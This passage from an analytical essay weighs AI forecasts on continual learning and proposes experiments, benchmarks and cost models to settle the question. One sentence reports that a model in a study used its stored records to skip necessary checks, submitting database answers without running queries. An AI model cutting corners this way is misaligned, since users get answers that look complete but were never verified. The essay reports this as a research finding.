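| Amodei, 2023 | In three years, an hour's conversation will hardly distinguish a model from a well-educated person | Scaling trend | Right, in Patel's judgement |
| Amodei, 2025 | Models will write 90% of code in three to six months | Trend in coding | Met at Anthropic and some customers, by his account |
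| Douglas and Bricken, 2025 | Reliable computer use, including taxes, by the end of 2026 | Progress in training | Due now, unconfirmed |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI can do a small business's taxes by 2028 | GPT‑2 to GPT‑4 took four years | Not due |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns any office job as a person does by 2032 | Human employees, and the seven years since GPT‑1 | Not due |
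| Douglas, for 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | Not given | Unsolved in August, according to Patel |
| Patel, December 2025 | By 2030, AI companies earn hundreds of billions without automating all knowledge work | Past abilities that looked sufficient and weren't | Not due, but revenue is ahead of schedule |
| Amodei, early 2026 | A good chance of solving continual learning in one or two years | Research under way | Due by early 2028 |
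| Amodei, early 2026 | Roughly even odds on an AI video editor as good as a human with six months' experience, in one to three years | Scaling trend | Due by early 2029 |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | By the end of 2026, models succeed half the time at easily checked software tasks that take people years | Trend in coding | METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable |
| Patel, June 2026 | More demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026 | Problems that training can't anticipate | Not due |

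LeCun's forecast failed quickly. GPT‑4 could answer questions like his in 2023, and most of its training text predated his interview, so it probably hadn't learned the answer from him. He was right that people learn such facts by watching, but he assumed there was no other way to learn them. Together, many sentences about spilled drinks and sliding plates apparently contain enough information. LeCun may still be right that text is a poor source for finer physical skills, such as folding laundry.

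Amodei and Patel disagree less about continual learning than their reputations suggest. Amodei gave it a good chance of arriving by early 2028. Patel gave even odds for 2032, and in December 2025 he said the human-level version was five to ten years away. The evidence so far favours neither forecast. In May 2026, *What are the real problems of continual learning?* described it as an area where many people see one of the largest gaps between humans and AI, and in August Patel still wrote about it as something yet to come. Only Douglas's forecast for 2026 looks likely to be wrong.

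Revenue has moved faster than Patel expected. In December 2025 he argued that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on models that could do what knowledge workers do, and that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude short of that. He didn't accept slow adoption of new technology as the explanation, because businesses hire strangers all the time and a model could read a company's files in minutes. Amodei blamed ordinary delays, such as legal review, security checks and managers having to plan a rollout to 3,000 developers.

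Patel puts wages worldwide at more than $50 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue reached $9–10 billion in 2025, by Amodei's account, and OpenAI's finance chief put its annual revenue rate above $20 billion. Wages were therefore about 1,700 times the two companies' revenue, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than four. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) give later figures from unnamed sources. If those figures are right, the ratio had fallen to about 370 by September 2026.

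Patel had expected AI companies to reach revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, along with significant progress on continual learning. They are approaching that revenue without having solved continual learning, as Amodei said they could. But this revenue isn't evidence that models are replacing workers, because many customers are buying tools for the staff they already have.

These twelve forecasts are not a fair sample, and counting hits for each side would be misleading. People remember LeCun's example because it failed clearly, while a cautious forecast that came true would have attracted little attention. Several entries concern the same event, so one breakthrough would settle them together. People who expect fast progress choose earlier dates, so their successes and failures show up first. Only three of the twelve have a clear result so far, and for two of those the judge was a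 participant in the argument.

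## Which tests would tell the two views apart?

Most of the forecasts are about events that could have several causes. For example, AI companies could reach a revenue forecast because their models learn on the job, or because the models sell well without doing so. Controlled tests can separate such causes, and some would give an answer within months. Amodei expects broad training and in-context learning to be enough, while Patel, Sutton and Byrnes expect models that stop learning after release to fall short in long jobs.

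### An experience curve

The most direct test would keep a model in one real job for six months. The video company would start a model and a newly hired editor on the same day and give them the same feedback. It would keep the same version of the model throughout, because an upgrade in month three would look like learning. It would also run a second copy of the model and delete that copy's notes every evening. The host would grade edits of comparable interviews from all three on day 1 and again in month 6, without knowing which of them made each edit.

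Amodei's view predicts that the copy with notes will do at least as well as the editor in month 6. That copy can study the whole archive on its first day, so its curve might be almost flat, and its level of performance matters as well as its rate of improvement. If it stopped improving after a few weeks and the editor overtook it, as Patel expects, the result would count against Amodei. If it kept up with the editor while the copy without notes fell well behind, the result would count against Patel. If even the copy without notes matched the editor, the job would not have required learning.

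Several benchmarks from 2026 are short versions of this test. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave models series of related problems in six fields. In one series, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, using as few queries as it can. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables. They ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

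gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The gain is the improvement from experience as a share of the improvement possible. A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the input, had a gain of 25.4%. Elaborate memory systems mostly did worse. With GPT‑5.4, the playbook method ACE had a gain of 8.6%, compared with 20.1% for keeping the history in the input, and cost more than three times as much. Models often kept wrong early conclusions despite feedback. Models with fixed weights can therefore learn from experience, but each series has only tens of problems, far fewer than an employee meets in six months.

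*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also tested people. The researchers wrote 20 text games with hidden rules that players could not guess from general knowledge. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. Models and students played each game five or ten times. The last column compares the average score in the first two or three rounds with the average in the last two or three.

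| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT‑6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its input. The improvement depended on memory. In a simpler harness, Opus 5 improved by 11.4 points when it kept complete records of earlier rounds and got 5.1 points worse when it kept none.

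The best people still reached the highest peak scores, but this comparison favours them. The human figure for each game is the best result among 21 to 30 players, whereas each model's figure is an average over three trials. A typical student probably did worse than the leading models. So over five or ten rounds, having fixed weights doesn't seem to make a model do worse than people. Patel's claim is about much longer periods, in which records pile up and people keep improving.

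Results on realistic office work are harder to interpret. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests models on 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task is a series of five assignments that build on one another, and a model must pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt.

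Those scores don't show whether Opus 5 learned from one assignment to the next. A system that learned nothing and had a fixed 75% chance of passing each assignment would get almost the same result. It would pass 46% of the assignments, since failing one rules out the rest, and finish 24% of the ladders (0.75⁵). But Opus 5 could also have learned and still scored this way if later assignments are harder. The benchmark's developers say that measuring what memory contributes across tasks would take a separate run with the system's memory reset before each task.

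*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) includes that kind of comparison. An agent works through five series of 100 subtasks, saving reusable skills, and the researchers compare its results with results from doing the subtasks independently. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to machine learning research and measures whether earlier projects change where an agent starts, what it explores and how well it finishes. Both designs could run for longer, which would make them more informative about Patel's claim.

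### Environments that training left out

Amodei expects RL on a wide range of tasks to produce general ability. A developer could test this by training separate copies of one pretrained model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task. Each copy would get the same total number of attempts, so that only variety differed, as in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiment. The developer would then test the copies on kinds of task that none had been trained on.

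The meaning of the result depends largely on which tasks the training leaves out. If the training includes one spreadsheet program and the test uses another, success shows very little. An independent group should choose the test tasks before training starts and include some subjects that pretraining covers thinly, because earlier RL experiments showed the least transfer there.

If Amodei is right, success on the unpractised tasks will rise with variety and approach success on the practised ones. Patel takes developers' spending on environments as a hint that their models generalise poorly, so he should expect a gap between the two kinds of task to persist.

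A result in between is quite likely. Suppose the copies succeed at 80% of the practised tasks, and at 30%, 45% and 60% of the new ones as the number of kinds rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Each tenfold increase adds 15 points, so at that rate closing the gap would take more than 20,000 kinds. Amodei would be right that variety helps, but Patel could fairly reply that nobody would build 20,000 kinds of environment by hand. The developer should therefore report how fast the gap closes as kinds are added and what closing it would cost.

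The test should also include work that no program can check. Amodei told Patel that models already generalise substantially from checkable tasks to others, but that his remaining doubt is about tasks that can't be checked, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He said that if he is wrong, models will master everything checkable but only part of the rest. The small RL experiments described earlier are all much smaller than this test would need to be.

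### Notes or new weights at the same cost

A third test would compare a large model that keeps notes with a smaller one that updates its weights, on the same stream of work and for the same total cost. If each of n tasks costs c to run and adds g tokens of notes, and the model reads all its notes every time at a price of r per token, the large model costs

n·c + r·g·n(n − 1)/2

The smaller model costs n·c′ + U over n tasks, where c′ is its cost per task and U is the total cost of its updates. The total cost of reading notes rises with the square of the number of tasks, so the comparison depends on the workload. At 1,000 tokens of notes per interview and $5 per million tokens, the video company would pay about $100 to reread its notes over a year of 200 interviews. A support desk with 50,000 requests a year would fill a million-token input after 1,000 requests. From then on, it would pay $5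 per request to read the notes, or about $250,000 over the year. Caching and summaries would reduce both figures.

The larger model will probably start ahead. Sutton and Javed's view predicts that the smaller one will overtake it as the stream gets longer, especially if the work keeps changing. If it never did, even over thousands of tasks, that would count against their view. An early and growing lead for the smaller model would count against Amodei's claim that in-context learning may be enough.

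The nearest existing experiment held the model fixed and varied how it learned. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 9 billion weights on 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one code library and correcting queries to one database. They scored the first attempts at each task before the model could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier ones.

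| What changed as the model worked | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Weights, by RL | 37.0% |
| Input, with records of past attempts | 49.4% |
| Input and weights, by RL | 51.6% |

Putting records in the input raised success by 20.6 points, while RL raised it by 8.2. The model also used the records to skip necessary work, and in the database setting it increasingly submitted answers without running a query first. Adding RL brought back much of the checking, which may explain why the combination did best. However, the combination beat records alone by 2.2 points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

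This supports Amodei for tasks of this kind, but the experiment has three limitations. The streams had only 21 to 44 tasks, and on the longest one RL alone did as well as the best use of records. The weight updates changed only a small adapter, not the whole network. Most tasks were programming and the rest were simple measurements in a simulated laboratory, so the experiment doesn't address Byrnes's proposed test with textbooks on an unknown subject. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fallah and colleagues in which weight updates did better than in-context learning at following adversarial instructions.

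In every round of RL, the model also made 16 attempts at a task, and the program scored them all. A real job wouldn't offer that advantage, because the host wouldn't grade 16 versions of every interview.

The test should fix cost, because size and cost don't always rise together. In Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% at $7.60 per run, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% at $49.60. For $49.60, a company could run Gemini 3 Flash six times, or run it once and spend the remaining $42 on updating its weights. Asawa and colleagues tested no system that updates its weights, so their results can't show whether the updates would be worth the money.

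### Unfamiliar worlds

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests how well a model learns in environments it has never seen. The environments are two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. A player has to try actions to learn what they do, discover what counts as winning and plan how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

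If a model with fixed weights can't learn anything really new, it should do badly at these games however long it plays. If in-context learning is enough, the model should approach human efficiency. GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, which seemed to support the pessimists' view.

By September, the evidence had changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's context management. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's system also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

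| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The higher score also cost less to achieve, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With OpenAI's system and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July why memory mattered so much. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised GPT‑5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

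Astra's weights were identical in both harnesses, so memory accounts for the gap of 37 points between its best scores. Its score of 99.9% in one harness shows that memory outside the weights is enough to learn these games, and its 62.7% in the other shows that it depends on having the right kind of memory. A person who forgot his reasoning after every move would play badly too, so this dependence is not in itself a weakness. Neither harness updates the weights, so we can't infer from the gap whether weight updates would have worked better.

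The dependence matters more for long jobs. OpenAI's system resembles one unbroken session of work. The standard harness is closer to the video company's situation, where the model has its written notes from earlier interviews but not the reasoning behind them. The lower score may therefore better predict performance over six months of editing, although a model could write far more careful notes after an interview than it does between moves of a game.

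The games are also short. Participants attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, so the human baseline reflects roughly ten minutes of learning per game. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar puzzles, since 25 of the games are public, in which case the result would partly be evidence that RL generalises to new games.

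A harder version would require players to apply what they learned in one world to another. Half of the games in *Learn2Play Bench* change their characters or layout every round but keep the underlying rule. Li and colleagues compared these with versions that stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per round in the fixed versions but only 2.2 in the changing ones, while Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5. Weaker models sometimes repeated a choice because of its position on a menu, even after the menu had changed. Opus 5 applied what it had learned about one boss's preferences to the next boss. Some of the improvement in fixed games therefore comes from remembering particular moves, but the better models do learn rules.

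### What developers pay for

Developers' spending on training environments may also be evidence. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model how consultants make slides, so developers who pay for such training must expect their models to go on generalising poorly. But they might pay for it just because they want to sell to consultants.

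By Patel's reasoning, spending on custom environments should fall as models become better learners. If it fell sharply while models moved successfully into new jobs, that would count against his short-term pessimism. It would count against Amodei's view if every new job kept requiring its own environments.

Total spending is a poor measure, however, because of the savings from training a skill only once. If an environment costs E, and each of N customers would otherwise spend t on teaching the skill, the developer should build it whenever

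E < N·t

Suppose E is $1 million and better learning cuts t from $5,000 to $50. For a web browser with ten million users, building the environment pays as long as t is above ten cents, so the developer should still build it. For a specialised program with 2,000 users, the threshold is $500, so the developer should stop building environments once t falls to $50. Spending on environments for common tools could therefore stay high even if models learned a hundred times more cheaply. It could also fall without any improvement in learning, if models began building the environments themselves.

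How rare the skills are is therefore more informative than total spending. If developers still pay for environments that teach skills only a few thousand people will benefit from, their models probably can't learn those skills cheaply on the job. RL's growing share of Scale AI's business doesn't distinguish rare skills from common ones.

### Evidence that fits both views

A result helps to decide between two views only if one of them made it more likely. In terms of odds,

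new odds = old odds × P(result if Amodei is right) / P(result if Patel is right)

Suppose the model with notes has a 70% chance of keeping up with the new editor for six months if Amodei is right, and a 10% chance if Patel is right. Seeing it keep up would multiply the odds in favour of Amodei's view by seven. A rise in average benchmark scores next year would leave the odds unchanged if both views put its chance at 95%.

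Both views predict rising scores. Patel expects models to keep getting more impressive as fast as the optimists say, but to become useful more slowly. Even on a benchmark designed to measure learning, a high score may reflect what a model could already do. In *Continual Learning Bench*, GPT‑5.4 with a notepad earned a higher reward than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one, but its gain from experience was 7.8%, compared with 18.2% for Sonnet.

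High revenue would also be consistent with both views, because customers may pay for a model that learns their business or for one that never does but writes good code. Low revenue wouldn't distinguish the views either, since Patel and Amodei already disagree about why companies are slow to adopt AI.

A new model usually combines changes to pretraining, RL and the harness, so it's hard to tell from its release which of them mattered. Headlines can make this harder. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT‑5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. If the video company's edits improve in July because a developer released a better model in June, the old model hasn't learned anything from the host.

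The same caution applies to a product sold as continual learning. Patel predicted in December 2025 that developers would probably release one in 2026, and that it would be real progress but still years short of what people can do. Such a release would be evidence against his view only if customers' own copies kept getting better at their particular jobs.
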